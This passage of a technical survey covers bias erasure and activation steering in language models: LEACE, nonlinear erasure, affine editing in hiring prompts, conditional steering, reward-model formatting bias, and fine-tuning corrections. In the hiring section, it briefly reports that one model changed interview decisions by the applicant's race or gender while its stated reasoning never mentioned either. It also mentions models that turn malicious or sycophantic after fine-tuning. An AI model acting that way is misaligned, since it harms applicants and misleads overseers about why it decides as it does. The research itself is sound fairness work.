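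The size of the edit matters. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from every layer of several language models. They fitted LEACE one layer at a time, from first to last, because each edit changes the activations that later layers receive. LLaMA-7B's prediction loss rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. With an earlier method that also blocks linear classifiers but makes larger edits, the loss rose to 3.24, which is worse than guessing each token from its overall frequency (2.90). Deleting the same number of random directions left the loss at 0.69. But even the smallest edit can badly damage a model's predictions if they depend on the concept. After LEACE, Pythia-6.9B did worse than frequency guessing, with a loss of 3.57 against 2.66.

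To test LEACE on gender bias, Belrose and colleagues also used the Bias in Bios dataset and the last layer of BERT. They measured bias by the true-positive-rate gap, which is the share of women in a profession whom the classifier labels correctly minus the same share for men. They combined the gaps across professions as a root mean square. LEACE reduced this figure from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy at predicting professions fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. The correlation between a profession's gap and its share of women fell from 0.867 to 0.392.

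Refitting the profession classifier to the erased activations raised its accuracy to 78.1%, but the gap went back up to 0.158, so about two-thirds of the improvement disappeared. The theorem does not rule this out. LEACE gives men and women the same average activation across all biographies, but the averages for male and female nurses can still differ, and a refitted classifier can use that difference.

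### The "lipstick" objection

Hila Gonen and Yoav Goldberg argued in *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019) that debiasing methods for word embeddings mostly hid the bias. After debiasing, including with the method of Bolukbasi and colleagues, words that had been strongly male-biased or female-biased in the original vectors still clustered by their original bias. A classifier trained on some of these words could also predict the original bias of others.

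They argued that a word's position along a gender direction is only one symptom of the bias. After the projection, "nurse" may be no closer to "she" than to "he", but it can still be close to "receptionist" and other stereotypically female jobs. The stereotype remains in the distances between words, even when each word is neutral by the original measure.

Later methods partly meet this objection. The Word Embedding Association Test can, for example, compare men's and women's first names by how much closer they are to scientific words than to artistic ones. Ravfogel and colleagues found that Bolukbasi and colleagues' method left the score on this test at 1.63, while R-LACE reduced it to 0.77 by removing one direction. R-LACE also made the clusters much less distinct, but a small neural network could still recover the words' former bias with more than 90% accuracy.

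A bias arguably doesn't have to be made unreadable if nothing uses it, as in the corrected toy screener and some of Fel and colleagues' Waterbirds models.

The erasure experiments support half of this reply, confirming that how well a probe can read gender from a model's representations is a poor measure of the model's bias. Ravfogel and colleagues also tested a BERT model they had fine-tuned to predict professions. R-LACE cut a linear probe's accuracy at predicting gender from 96.9% to 54.6%, but the true-positive-rate gap only fell from 0.123 to 0.117, a change smaller than the variation between training runs.

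The other half of the reply, that leftover information is harmless, is true only while the rest of the model stays the same. When Belrose and colleagues refitted their profession classifier, the new classifier used information that the old one had not used. A developer who relies on this reply should therefore test the model's decisions directly, for example by swapping names on résumés, and repeat the test whenever someone retrains a component that reads the activations.

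A probe can also fail to detect information that is still there. Ravfogel and colleagues fine-tuned BERT against an adversary, a second classifier trained to predict gender while BERT was trained to make it fail. By the end of training, the adversary's accuracy was close to chance, but a newly trained classifier predicted gender with over 99% accuracy. The model's true-positive-rate gap was also no smaller than that of BERT fine-tuned without the adversary.

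### Why linear erasure leaves traces

Linear erasure equalises the groups' averages, and two groups can differ in many other ways. Suppose that after erasure, men's résumés lie at −1 or 1 along some direction and women's lie at −3 or 3, in equal numbers. Both groups average zero, so a linear probe trained in the usual way learns to ignore this direction. But squaring the position gives 1 for every man and 9 for every woman. A neural network's later layers can compute something similar, and could then identify gender perfectly. (A cut-off at 2 would also pick out half the women, which is why the LEACE theorem is about losses and not accuracy.)

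Ravfogel and colleagues advise using linear erasure only when the result feeds into a linear classifier, as in the last layer of a network. This seriously limits its use in language models, where useful concept directions often lie in the middle layers, with many nonlinear layers after them.

*Kernelized Concept Erasure* (Ravfogel, Vargas and colleagues, 2022) extended erasure to nonlinear features by using kernels, which are formulas for the similarity of two activations. Using a kernel is equivalent to running a linear method on a larger set of features, such as squares and products of the original numbers. On GloVe vectors, the erasure worked fairly well against a classifier with the same kernel. With polynomial kernels, for instance, such a classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from over 99% to an average of 59%. However, a polynomial classifier with different settings still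 scored 98%, and a neural network with one hidden layer scored 97% whichever kernel was used for the erasure. Each kernel defines its own features, so removing gender from one set can leave it intact in another.

The same experiment is more evidence that readability and bias don't always change together. The association between names and scientific or artistic fields fell from 1.56 to about 0.74, and linear erasure reduced it as much as any of the nonlinear kernels did.

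Belrose and colleagues conjecture that nobody can reliably hide a concept from every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless they know in detail how the data were generated. In the worst case, activations could carry the concept in encrypted form, and finding it would be as hard as breaking the encryption.

### Nonlinear erasure and its cost

More recent methods try to make the groups' whole distributions match. Saillenfest and Lemberger (2025), in *Nonlinear Concept Erasure*, present one called LEOPARD, which measures the mismatch by the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

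MMD² = average *k*(*a*, *a*′) + average *k*(*b*, *b*′) − 2 × average *k*(*a*, *b*).

Here *a* and *a*′ are activations from one group, *b* and *b*′ are from the other, and *k* is a similarity measure that is close to 1 for nearby points and close to 0 for distant ones. If the groups have identical distributions, members of different groups are as similar on average as members of the same group, and the terms cancel. With the kernel that LEOPARD uses, they cancel only if the distributions are identical. LEOPARD learns an orthogonal projection that makes the MMD small while keeping a chosen number of dimensions. The method works poorly on strong linear signals, so the better version applies a form of LEACE first.

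On Bias in Bios, keeping 150 dimensions reduced the accuracy of a nonlinear gender probe from 99.4% to 55.9%, where always guessing the majority gender would give 53.5%. Profession accuracy fell from 80.0% to 65.5%. Keeping only 50 dimensions lowered the probe's accuracy by another 1.8 points, to 54.1%, but lowered profession accuracy by another 11.4 points, also to 54.1%.

Some of this loss is unavoidable. For example, if a dataset has equal numbers of nurses and surgeons, and 80% of the nurses are women and 80% of the surgeons are men, anyone who knows a person's profession can guess their gender correctly 80% of the time. An activation that contains no information about gender therefore can't reliably identify the profession. Real professions are also unevenly split by gender, so complete erasure has to remove information needed for the task.

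The fairness results suggest stopping well short of that. Keeping 350 dimensions reduced the true-positive-rate gap from 0.156 to 0.104 but lowered profession accuracy by 6.8 points. Keeping only 250 lowered accuracy by another 2.6 points without reducing the gap further, although it weakened the link between a profession's gap and its share of women. In the experiment by Ravfogel and colleagues, removing one linear direction had reduced the gap from 0.145 to 0.109 with almost no loss of accuracy. The two studies used different classifiers, so the comparison is rough, but a developer who wants fairer decisions and doesn't need to hide gender in the representation has good reason to try linear erasure first.

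The trade-off also depends on the method. Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, train two networks together. An encoder *e* turns an activation *x* into a code of 512 numbers, and a decoder *d* rebuilds the activation from the code and the gender label *c*. Training minimises

‖*x* − *d*(*e*(*x*), *c*)‖² + *λ* × dependence(*e*(*x*), *c*).

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, a statistical measure of dependence that is zero only if the code and the label are independent. *λ* sets the weight of this second term. Because the decoder receives the gender label separately, the code can omit gender and still keep everything else needed to rebuild the activation.

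On BERT activations, a nonlinear probe predicted gender from the code with about 56% accuracy, while profession accuracy was about 74%. At the same level of erasure, an earlier method called Obliviator kept profession accuracy at about 56%, or 61% with access to the profession labels. Simai and colleagues used a stronger probe than much of the earlier work, with five hidden layers, so a weak probe doesn't explain the result. However, they report the best of five training runs for each setting.

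The table compares the methods on BERT activations from Bias in Bios. Arrows separate the values before and after erasure, and dashes mark missing figures. The studies prepared the data differently and trained different classifiers, so their starting values differ.

| Method | Gender probe | Gender accuracy after erasure | Profession accuracy | True-positive-rate gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP, 100 directions removed | Linear | 53.2% | 79.1% → 71.9% | 0.145 → 0.099 |
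| R-LACE, 1 direction removed | Linear | 52.5% | 79.1% → 78.9% | 0.145 → 0.109 |
| LEACE | Linear | Chance | 79.3% → 77.3% | 0.198 → 0.084 (0.158 after refitting) |
| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions kept | Nonlinear | 55.9% | 80.0% → 65.5% | – |
| LEOPARD, 50 dimensions kept | Nonlinear | 54.1% | 80.0% → 54.1% | 0.156 → 0.082 |
| Encoder and decoder | Nonlinear | About 56% | 80.5% → about 74% | – |

Simai and colleagues prove that if the reconstruction is perfect and the code is fully independent of gender, the code keeps as much information about the activation as any gender-free code could. The proof requires everything else in the activation to be independent of gender, which the uneven split of professions contradicts. Real training also only approximates the two conditions. The researchers tested whether the code was independent of the dialect labels in a dataset of tweets. They never detected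 dependence in samples of 1,000 tweets, but they detected it in 13 of 20 samples of 5,000. They state that erasure does not guarantee fairness and that incomplete erasure can give false reassurance.

Erasing one bias also sometimes makes another worse, which a task score does not measure. The 512-number code cannot directly repair an existing model, because the model's later layers cannot take it as input. A developer would have to train a new classifier on the code or use the decoder to turn it back into an ordinary activation. The decoder needs a gender label, so it produces an activation with gender set to a chosen value rather than erased.

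## Shifting activations while the model runs

Projection moves every activation to zero along the concept direction, even when activations normally lie far from zero. Developers can instead make smaller edits that move activations to a neutral value or leave most of them unchanged. They make these edits during the forward pass, the computation that takes an input through the model's layers to an output. The weights don't change, and the correction lasts only while the added code runs.

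### Steering, affine editing and conditional steering

The simplest edit adds a steering vector *v* to an activation *x*:

*x*′ = *x* + *αv*.

The number *α* sets the strength of the shift, and a negative value reverses it. Gupta and colleagues steered this way by subtracting a multiple of their bias direction at every layer.

A steering vector for gender cannot reliably make a screener treat two applicants alike, because it moves both by the same amount. In the toy screener's earlier layer, the résumé with activation (3, 2) under a man's name has activation (1.8, 0.4) under a woman's name, if the name has its average effect. Subtracting *u* = (0.6, 0.8) from both gives (2.4, 1.2) and (1.2, −0.4), which are still 2 apart. If the rest of the screener is linear, the gap between the two scores also stays the same. Researchers therefore usually build debiasing vectors from the difference between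 biased and unbiased answers, so that steering makes unbiased answers more likely.

Affine concept editing moves every activation to the same neutral position *m* along a direction *u* of length one:

*x*′ = *x* − (*x·u* − *m*)*u*.

With *m* = 0, this is the orthogonal projection. A better choice is the midpoint between the two groups' averages, which in the toy screener is halfway between 3.6 and 1.6, or 2.6. The résumé at (3, 2) has position 3.4, so the edit moves it by 0.8, to (2.52, 1.36), whereas projection to zero moved it by 3.4. With the woman's name, its position is 1.4, and the edit moves it by 1.2 in the opposite direction, to the same point. The later layers now receive identical activations for the two versions, with values in the ordinary range.

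LEACE gives the same result as affine editing if the groups are equally large and *u* is a principal axis of the activations, meaning that positions along *u* are uncorrelated with positions at right angles to it. Equal groups put the overall average at the midpoint, and the second condition makes the best linear probe point along *u*. The toy screener meets only the first condition, so LEACE moved this résumé by only 0.11. Over all résumés, the mean squared move is 9.8 for projection to zero, 3.1 for affine editing and 2.4 for LEACE. Affine editing thus gets most of LEACE's reduction in movement without the full covariance matrix, which has millions of entries in a real layer.

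Conditional steering runs a detector on the activation and adds the vector only if the detector fires, so it needs an accurate detector. Suppose the toy screener subtracts the average gender difference, (1.2, 1.6), from any activation whose position along *u* is above 2.6. The résumé at (3, 2) moves to (1.8, 0.4), where it would be under the woman's name. But this cut-off identifies gender correctly only about 76% of the time, so the edit would miss about a quarter of the men's résumés and wrongly shift about a quarter of the women's. The gap between the averages would shrink only from 2 to about 1.

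Developers can apply any of these edits at one layer or at many, and to every token or only the last. For a steering vector, they also have to choose *α*. If it is too small, the answers don't change, and if it is too large, the later layers receive activations unlike any they handled in training. Developers usually try several values on a validation set (examples set aside for such choices) while checking the model's score on a general test such as MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. Affine editing doesn't require tuning a strength, because the group averages determine *m*.

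### Race and gender in realistic hiring prompts

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) is the most thorough test of affine editing on hiring. Language models decided whether to interview applicants, using about 110 real IT résumés with names and pronouns that signalled a Black or White man or woman. Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions, ranging from a reminder about discrimination law to a long statement on fair hiring. With simple prompts, the instructions seemed to work, as the average race gap in the four open models was at most about 2 percentage points.

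The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the job's location, the company's name and text from its careers page. Despite the same instructions, gaps of up to 12 points appeared in interview rates. With text from Meta's careers page, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash showed race gaps of 6 to 9 points. The gaps favoured Black applicants over White ones and women over men. Gao and colleagues found the same direction by race in most newer models. When the researchers deleted the phrases about diversity from Meta's text, the gaps stayed about the same size.

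The race gap disappeared when the closed models reasoned before answering, but it returned when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. On 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet's decision changed with the applicant's race or gender, but its reasoning never mentioned either.

Karvonen and Marks could edit only the open models. They estimated the directions from short decision scenarios that Alex Tamkin and colleagues had generated with a language model in 2023, rather than from résumés, so the experiment tested whether the directions generalise. An earlier attempt by Dang Nguyen and Chenhao Tan to erase race from two smaller models had roughly halved the bias but generalised poorly between prompt templates.

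For each layer, Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations over all tokens for each group and took the difference between the averages. They divided each component of the difference by its standard deviation, then scaled the result to length one. While the model ran, they moved every token's activation at every layer to the midpoint between the groups, for both race and gender.

Dividing by the standard deviations is a compromise. In the toy screener, it would tilt the direction 12 degrees away from *u* and leave a gap of about 0.4 between the groups' averages. However, it reduced the damage to the Gemma-3 models' MMLU scores. These models were also the reason for choosing affine editing. Projection to zero had worked on Gemma-2 and Mistral in early trials, but it left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. Karvonen and Marks suggest that these models' unusually large activations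 may be the cause.

The table gives the results with Meta's text, averaged over the four instructions. Gaps are in percentage points, with the favoured group named.

| Model | Race gap | Gender gap | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 11.6 (Black) → 0.6 (White) | 6.8 (women) → 2.4 (women) | 79.9% → 79.8% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 10.3 (Black) → 0.2 (Black) | 2.6 (women) → 0.7 (women) | 73.2% → 69.5% |
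| Gemma-3 27B | 3.8 (Black) → 0.5 (Black) | 2.0 (women) → 1.1 (women) | 77.3% → 76.2% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 2.1 (Black) → 0.5 (White) | 0.3 (women) → 0.5 (men) | 75.7% → 75.2% |

The edit almost eliminated the race gaps. It worked about as well with General Motors' text and a demand for highly selective hiring, where it cut average race gaps from between 2.5 and 5.7 points to 0.6 points or less.

After editing, Gemma-3 12B's average gender gap was only 0.7 points, but the model still favoured women by 5.4 points under one instruction and men by 3.2 points under another. The gap under each instruction was measured on about 220 pairs. If the model treats the two applicants differently in 5% of pairs, the margin of error is about 3 points, so some of the variation between instructions is probably noise. The data also cannot rule out remaining gaps of a point or two.

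Editing can also change how many applicants get interviews. With Meta's text, Gemma-3 12B accepted about 48% of White applicants and 59% of Black applicants before editing, and 67% of all applicants afterward. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to correcting the bias, but closing the gap does not by itself raise the overall rate above both groups' original rates. With simple prompts, where there was little bias to correct, the overall rate changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. An employer would need to monitor the overall acceptance rate as well as the gap between groups.

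The college test checked for bias that remains after names are removed. The researchers added membership of a college alumni network to anonymised résumés. The college was either Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or Georgetown or Emory, which are mostly White. Mistral and Gemma-3 12B each favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges by 7.6 points on average. Editing with the same directions reduced Mistral's gap to 1.0 point. It slightly overcorrected Gemma-3 12B, which then favoured applicants from the other colleges by 2.1 points.

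Karvonen and Marks acknowledge that a college can suggest prestige or region as well as race. Their best evidence that race caused the gap is that the gap nearly disappeared when they edited activations along a race direction derived from unrelated scenarios. This result also suggests that the direction captures more than a list of names.

### Steering toward less stereotyped answers

In *Shifting Perspectives*, Siddique, Khalid and colleagues (2025) compared steering vectors with other corrections on one model, Mistral 7B Instruct. They made a vector for each of eight kinds of bias in the BBQ benchmark, including age, disability, gender and race. For each vector, they used 300 pairs of prompts with the same question but different answers at the end, one less stereotyped than the other. The vector was the first principal component of the differences in activations within each pair.

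To choose where to steer, they checked at which layer a linear classifier could first separate the two kinds of prompt. This was layer 13 or 14 for every vector, and validation accuracy also rose there, so they steered at those two layers. They tried strengths between −2 and 2. A strength of 1.6 gave the best average, raising BBQ validation accuracy by 13.6 points and lowering MMLU accuracy by 3.8 points. BBQ accuracy fell at higher strengths.

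The comparison included three alternatives:

- **Prompting:** an instruction to be fair and avoid stereotypes.
- **Self-Debias:** the model writes several answers, judges whether each contains social bias, and returns one that passes.
- **Fine-tuning:** further training on the BBQ data used for the vectors, with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights.

The table shows results averaged over the kinds of bias in each test. CLEAR-Bias measures how often a model avoids stereotypes when prompts use known tricks for getting around its safeguards. The StereoSet score combines fairness with language ability, and 100 is ideal.

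| Method | BBQ | CLEAR-Bias | StereoSet | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 52.1 | 68.5 | 70.6 | 50.7 |
| Prompting | 61.1 | 73.7 | 67.3 | 34.4 |
| Self-Debias | 55.4 | 70.1 | – | 41.0 |
| Fine-tuning | 58.4 | 70.7 | 79.4 | 27.3 |
| Steering vectors | 65.0 | 76.8 | 71.6 | 46.8 |

Steering had the best average on BBQ and CLEAR-Bias and lowered the MMLU score the least. Fine-tuning was clearly better on StereoSet. The abstract claims that steering beat prompting and Self-Debias in all cases, but this is wrong for religion on BBQ, where steering scored 58.0, Self-Debias 62.0, prompting 65.7 and fine-tuning 67.3. The religion vector also made the StereoSet score worse than it was without correction.

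The alternatives were fairly weak. The fine-tuned model's MMLU score is barely above the 25% expected from guessing, which Siddique and colleagues attribute to overfitting. A gentler training run might have done much better. The one-sentence prompt lowered the model's MMLU score by 16 points, so this small 2023 model seems unusually sensitive to added instructions. The experiment shows that steering can help a model like this one, but it is poor evidence that steering beats well-executed fine-tuning.

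Steering every input can also spoil answers that were already right. About half of BBQ's questions give enough information to answer, so a vector that makes "cannot tell" more likely will sometimes cause an error. Li, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *FairSteer*, addressed this with conditional steering. They trained a linear detector to predict, from the last token's activation, whether a model was about to give a stereotyped answer. When the detector gave a probability of bias above 50%, they added a steering vector, without scaling it, at one layer between layers 13 and 15, depending on the model. The vector was the average difference between activations for unbiased and biased answers, computed from 110 pairs of BBQ prompts. They chose the layer by accuracy on 2,200 BBQ examples.

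Across six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, BBQ accuracy rose by 11 to 25 points. Llama-3-8B scored 71.0% without correction and 62.2% when the vector was always on, but 90.2% when the detector controlled it. MMLU scores fell by at most 0.4 points.

Li and colleagues drew the detector's training examples from the full set of 58,492 BBQ questions, and BBQ was also the main test, so the gains there may overstate how well the method works on unfamiliar questions. CrowS-Pairs measures how often a model assigns a higher probability to a stereotypical sentence than to its counterpart, and a model with no preference would score 50%. The method lowered CrowS-Pairs scores by at most 1.5 points from starting values of 68–71%.

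The FairSteer paper also compares its method with causal-guided active learning (CAL), which finds patterns in a model's biased answers and adds a matching warning or counterexamples to the prompt. FairSteer was more accurate than CAL in 11 of 12 comparisons on BBQ. But a good prompt can still beat steering when the questions differ from those used to build the vector. On UNQOVER, a different set of questions about social groups, CAL did better for four of the six models when the prompts contained no worked examples. For Llama-3-8B, CAL scored 99.8% and FairSteer 58.0%, compared with 20.8% for the uncorrected model.

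### When the right correction depends on the answer

Conditional steering can also push activations in different directions for different inputs. *Mitigating Content Effects on Reasoning in Language Models Through Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (Valentino, Kim and colleagues, 2025) applies it to content effects, the tendency to judge an argument by whether its conclusion is believable. For example, "all apples are edible fruits" and "all apples are fruits" do not imply that all edible fruits are fruits, but a model may call the argument valid because the conclusion is true.

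The researchers generated about 16,000 arguments of this kind, crossing valid and invalid forms with plausible and implausible content. They ran eight instruction-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters on 2,400 training arguments. The steering vector was the average activation for correct judgements minus the average for incorrect ones. They added it at the last token, about three-quarters of the way through the layers, where probes predicted validity and plausibility most accurately.

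The content effect is the average of two accuracy gaps, one between plausible and implausible arguments and the other between valid and invalid arguments of the same plausibility. An unbiased model would score zero. For Llama-3.2-1B, steering reduced the content effect from 44.0 to 6.4 points and raised accuracy from 58.2% to 73.6%. For Gemma-2-9B, the effect fell from 8.5 to 1.9 points, but accuracy also fell, from 85.0% to 83.3%. These figures use the best steering strength between −3 and 3 for each model, apparently chosen on the test arguments, so they may slightly overstate the benefit.

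No fixed strength *α* helped Llama-3.2-3B or Qwen-2.5-3B when the prompt contained no worked examples. A negative *α* generally improved accuracy on valid arguments, and a positive *α* on invalid ones. The vector mostly changed how often the models answered "valid" rather than "invalid", so correcting one kind of error created more of the other.

Valentino and colleagues therefore chose the sign separately for each argument. They first adapted conditional activation steering (CAST), a method designed to control when chatbots refuse requests. Their version compares the activation with the average activations for valid and invalid arguments, then uses the sign for the closer average. Averages lose detail, so they also developed K-CAST, which stores the individual training activations and takes a majority vote among the new activation's nearest neighbours.

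| Model and method | Accuracy | Content effect |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, no steering | 77.8% | 17.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, CAST | 81.0% | 15.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, K-CAST | 92.6% | 4.0 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, no steering | 85.3% | 7.1 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, CAST | 85.9% | 4.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B, K-CAST | 85.3% | 5.2 |

The gain on Llama is large, but K-CAST's detector predicts whether the argument is valid, which is the question the model has to answer, so the method works partly by passing a classifier's answer on to the model's output. The result still shows that Llama encodes validity much better than it uses it. To correct biases more generally, the approach needs labelled examples of right answers, and for a decision such as whom to interview, there may be no agreed right answer.

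On a separate test of deduction, steering with the fixed vectors raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy from 49.6% to 53.6% but lowered Gemma-2-9B's from 62.2% to 52.2%.

### Formatting bias in reward models

In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) edited individual features of a sparse autoencoder, instead of a single direction, to correct reward models' preference for lists, headings and other formatting. They generated 500 pairs of answers with the same wording, one formatted in Markdown and one in plain text, and looked for features that were more active on the formatted version by a similar amount in every pair. The strongest candidates were mostly in layers 1 to 3. One responded to the double asterisks that mark bold text in Markdown.

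When the reward model scores an answer, SteerRM converts the activation at each selected layer into features, sets the chosen features to zero, and rebuilds the activation from the rest. It does this at every token except special ones such as start and end markers. The strength of the correction depends on how many features it removes, which was ten in total in the main experiments.

Sun and colleagues used RM-Bench to test six reward models built on Llama-3.1-8B. A model gets a test item right if it scores the correct answer above the wrong one. In the Easy part the correct answer has better formatting, in the Hard part the wrong answer does, and in the Normal part their formatting matches. The table shows accuracy averaged over the six models.

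| Method | Easy | Normal | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 88.1% | 74.2% | 46.2% |
| SteerRM | 83.0% | 73.1% | 53.5% |
| Subtracting the difference of means | 41.7% | 52.1% | 60.8% |

A reward model that ignored formatting should do about equally well on all three parts. SteerRM narrowed the difference between Easy and Hard from 42 points to about 30, so most of the bias remained. Accuracy fell by only about one point on the Normal part, where formatting cannot help or mislead. A Gemma-based reward model also improved on the Hard part, from 39.1% to 44.8%. The same procedure worked for politeness in a small test. Adding polite phrases to wrong answers lowered one model's accuracy from 65.5% to 61.0%, and removing politeness features raised it to 66.0%.

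The last row of the table is weaker evidence against simple steering than it looks, because the edit may have been too strong. Sun and colleagues argue that the difference of means mixes formatting with the quality of the content, so subtracting it destroys both. They may be right, but they subtracted the whole difference at each target layer, and each layer passes its changes on to the next, so the edit could have removed the same difference several times. Two of the six models developed a strong bias towards plain text, scoring about 20% on Easy and 81% on Hard, rather than becoming random, which also suggests that the push was too strong. A fairer comparison would tune the strength or use affine editing. Simple edits have worked in another case, where Fein and colleagues reduced reward models' length bias by deleting directions.

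### Running the correction in practice

All of these edits require access to the model's activations. An employer that uses a closed model over the internet lacks that access, so it could measure gaps like those Karvonen and Marks found but would have to ask the provider to fix them.

The software that runs the model must also support hooks, pieces of code that run when a layer finishes and can change its output. The edit then runs on every request, but editing one or two directions adds negligible computation. In Llama-3.1-8B, where activations have 4,096 numbers, affine editing for race and gender takes about 16,000 multiplications per token at each layer, while the layer itself takes roughly 200 million. A sparse autoencoder needs much more computation. Those in SteerRM have 131,072 features per layer, so a straightforward calculation of the features takes about 540 million multiplications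 per token at each edited layer, more than the layer's own computation. K-CAST must keep its training activations in memory and search them for each new argument.

The main practical advantage is that the developer can adjust the edit while the model is in use. If a change leads to complaints, setting the strength to zero restores the original model at the next request. In affine editing, the developer adjusts the strength by applying a fraction of the shift, from 0 to 1. The developer can also use the edit only for some tasks, such as neutralising gender while the toy screener scores a résumé, but not while it writes a summary that needs the right pronouns. The strength setting needs protection, because reversing its sign can make a model more biased.

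The edit can also disappear by accident. If a software update drops the hook, the model will keep answering and the old bias will return without an error message. A new version of the model will need new tests and perhaps new directions. Developers should therefore repeat the name-swap test on the live system after every update and check separately for side effects. The weights also remain biased, so anyone who copies them without the added code gets the original screener.

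## Writing the correction into the weights

A correction stored in the weights remains when someone copies the model or updates the software around it. Correcting a linear readout, the final step that turns an activation into a score, takes one line of arithmetic. Suppose the toy screener computes its score directly from the earlier layer's two numbers, with weights *w* = (1, 0.5). Its reliance on gender is *w·u* = 1 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 1.0, so moving an activation one unit along *u* raises the score by 1.0. Changing the name moves an activation by 2 on average. The résumé at (3, 2) therefore scores 4.0 under the man's name and 2.0 under the woman's.

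Subtracting the part of *w* that lies along *u* gives

*w*′ = *w* − (*w·u*)*u* = (1, 0.5) − (0.6, 0.8) = (0.4, −0.3).

Now *w*′*·u* = 0, and both versions of the résumé score 0.6. The activations are unchanged, at 3.4 and 1.4 along *u*, so the layer still encodes gender. Adding 2.6 to every score restores the original average and gives both versions 3.2, the same score that affine editing would have produced.

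In a deep network, many components use each layer's output, and some respond to gender nonlinearly. Developers can look for the components that carry the bias and remove them, or they can train the whole model to stop relying on it.

### Removing the components that carry a stereotype

An attention head is a component of a language model that passes information from one token to another. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 of them. In *BiasGym*, Islam, Borenstein and colleagues (2025) try to find the heads that produce a stereotype, such as the idea that people from a certain country are bad drivers. Real stereotypes give a weak and inconsistent signal, so the researchers first create a strong artificial one.

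The researchers have a language model write 500 short paragraphs that apply the stereotype to "Country X". They add a token for that country to the model's vocabulary and train only the token's vector on the paragraphs, which takes about five minutes on one graphics processor. They then ask 100 questions, once with the new token and once with a real country's name, and calculate how much each attention head's output favours the stereotyped answer over the ordinary one. They multiply the outputs of the highest-scoring heads by zero. Setting those heads' output weights to zero has the same effect, so the correction can be permanent.

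Islam and colleagues tested the method on about 500 prompts per stereotype with the names of real countries, and had language models rate how strongly each answer expressed the stereotype, from 0 to 3. The method lowered Llama-3.1-8B's average score over five stereotypes from 1.28 to 0.55, while the best prompt they tried lowered it to 0.65. Removing heads without the artificial token lowered it to 0.59, so the token added little on this model. The stereotype that people from some countries are good at maths was the hardest to remove, with its score falling from 1.78 to 0.97.

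### Fine-tuning with the concept removed or added

Fine-tuning can give a model a new bias. Helena Casademunt and colleagues introduced concept ablation fine-tuning in 2025 to prevent this. The developer first finds directions in the model's activations that correspond to the unwanted concepts. During fine-tuning, the software projects these directions out of the activations on every forward pass, so the model cannot reduce its training loss by using them. When training ends, the developer removes the projection and runs the model normally. The researchers tested the method mainly on models that start giving malicious answers to ordinary questions after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples. It made such answers about ten times rarer without hurting performance on the fine-tuning task.

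In the toy screener, the part of *w* along *u* has no effect on the score while the projection is in place, so training leaves it at its initial value, as Fel and colleagues point out. A readout that starts with no reliance on gender will still have none after training, but one that starts with a reliance of 1.0 will return to 1.0 once the developer removes the projection. Concept ablation is therefore better suited to preventing a new bias than to removing an existing one.

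Preventative steering adds the unwanted concept instead of removing it. Runjin Chen and colleagues proposed it in 2025 along with persona vectors, which are directions for character traits such as sycophancy. They estimate a persona vector as the difference between the mean activations for answers with and without the trait. They add this vector to the activations during fine-tuning and stop adding it after training. Because the activations already contain the trait during fine-tuning, the weights don't have to change to produce it, even if many training examples show it. In their experiments, this limited the growth of sycophancy and other traits with little loss in MMLU scores.

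Like ordinary steering, preventative steering moves every activation by the same amount, so it can't stop a model from learning to treat two groups differently. In the toy screener, adding 2*u* to every activation raises every score by 2.0. The readout can cancel this by lowering its constant by 2.0, leaving the weights at (1, 0.5). Fel and colleagues show that any linear readout with an adjustable constant can cancel such a shift. Preventative steering therefore makes more sense for a trait that appears across a model's answers, such as a flattering tone, than for unequal treatment of applicants.

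### Penalising reliance or expression

Mechanistic Shaping, which Fel and colleagues developed at the interpretability company Goodfire, adds a penalty to the training loss:

total loss = task loss + *λ* × penalty.

The penalty measures how much the model relies on or expresses an unwanted concept, and *λ* sets the penalty's weight. To penalise reliance, they choose a layer and a concept direction *v*, measure how much each example's score depends on the activation's position along *v*, and average the squares of these measurements across examples. They compare several ways of measuring this dependence, and the table gives the values of five for the toy résumé at (3, 2) with the biased weights (1, 0.5).

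| Measure | What it calculates | Value for the résumé |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | How fast the score changes as the activation moves along *v* | 1.0 |
| Gradient × Input | The gradient times the activation's position along *v* | 3.4 |
| Noise | Change in score after a random shift along *v* | The size of the shift |
| Shuffle | Change in score after substituting another example's position along *v* | −2.0, using the version with the woman's name |
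| Deletion | Change in score after setting the position along *v* to zero | −3.4 |

With the weights (0.4, −0.3), all five measures are zero. For a linear readout, each measure is a multiple of *w·v*, so it makes little difference which one the developer uses. Fel and colleagues also prove that if some readout can do the task as well as possible without using the concept, such a readout is optimal for training with any positive *λ*. This condition fails when the labels are biased. If the screener learns from past decisions that favoured men, ignoring gender makes it worse at predicting those decisions, and *λ* determines how much accuracy the developer gives up.

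The developer can instead penalize expression by using a probe or concept direction to score the model's output and subtracting a multiple of this score from the reward. This penalty is useful in reinforcement learning, where the model produces its own answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely.

### Shortcuts in bird pictures and chest X-rays

The Waterbirds experiments test the penalties on training data in which the background always matches the bird. Fel and colleagues first froze the image model and trained only a readout. All seven penalties they tried gave a worst-group accuracy above 95% with a linear readout and above 94% with a nonlinear one. Projection, LEACE and INLP did about as well, but they reduced the original background probe's accuracy to near chance, while the penalties left it unchanged.

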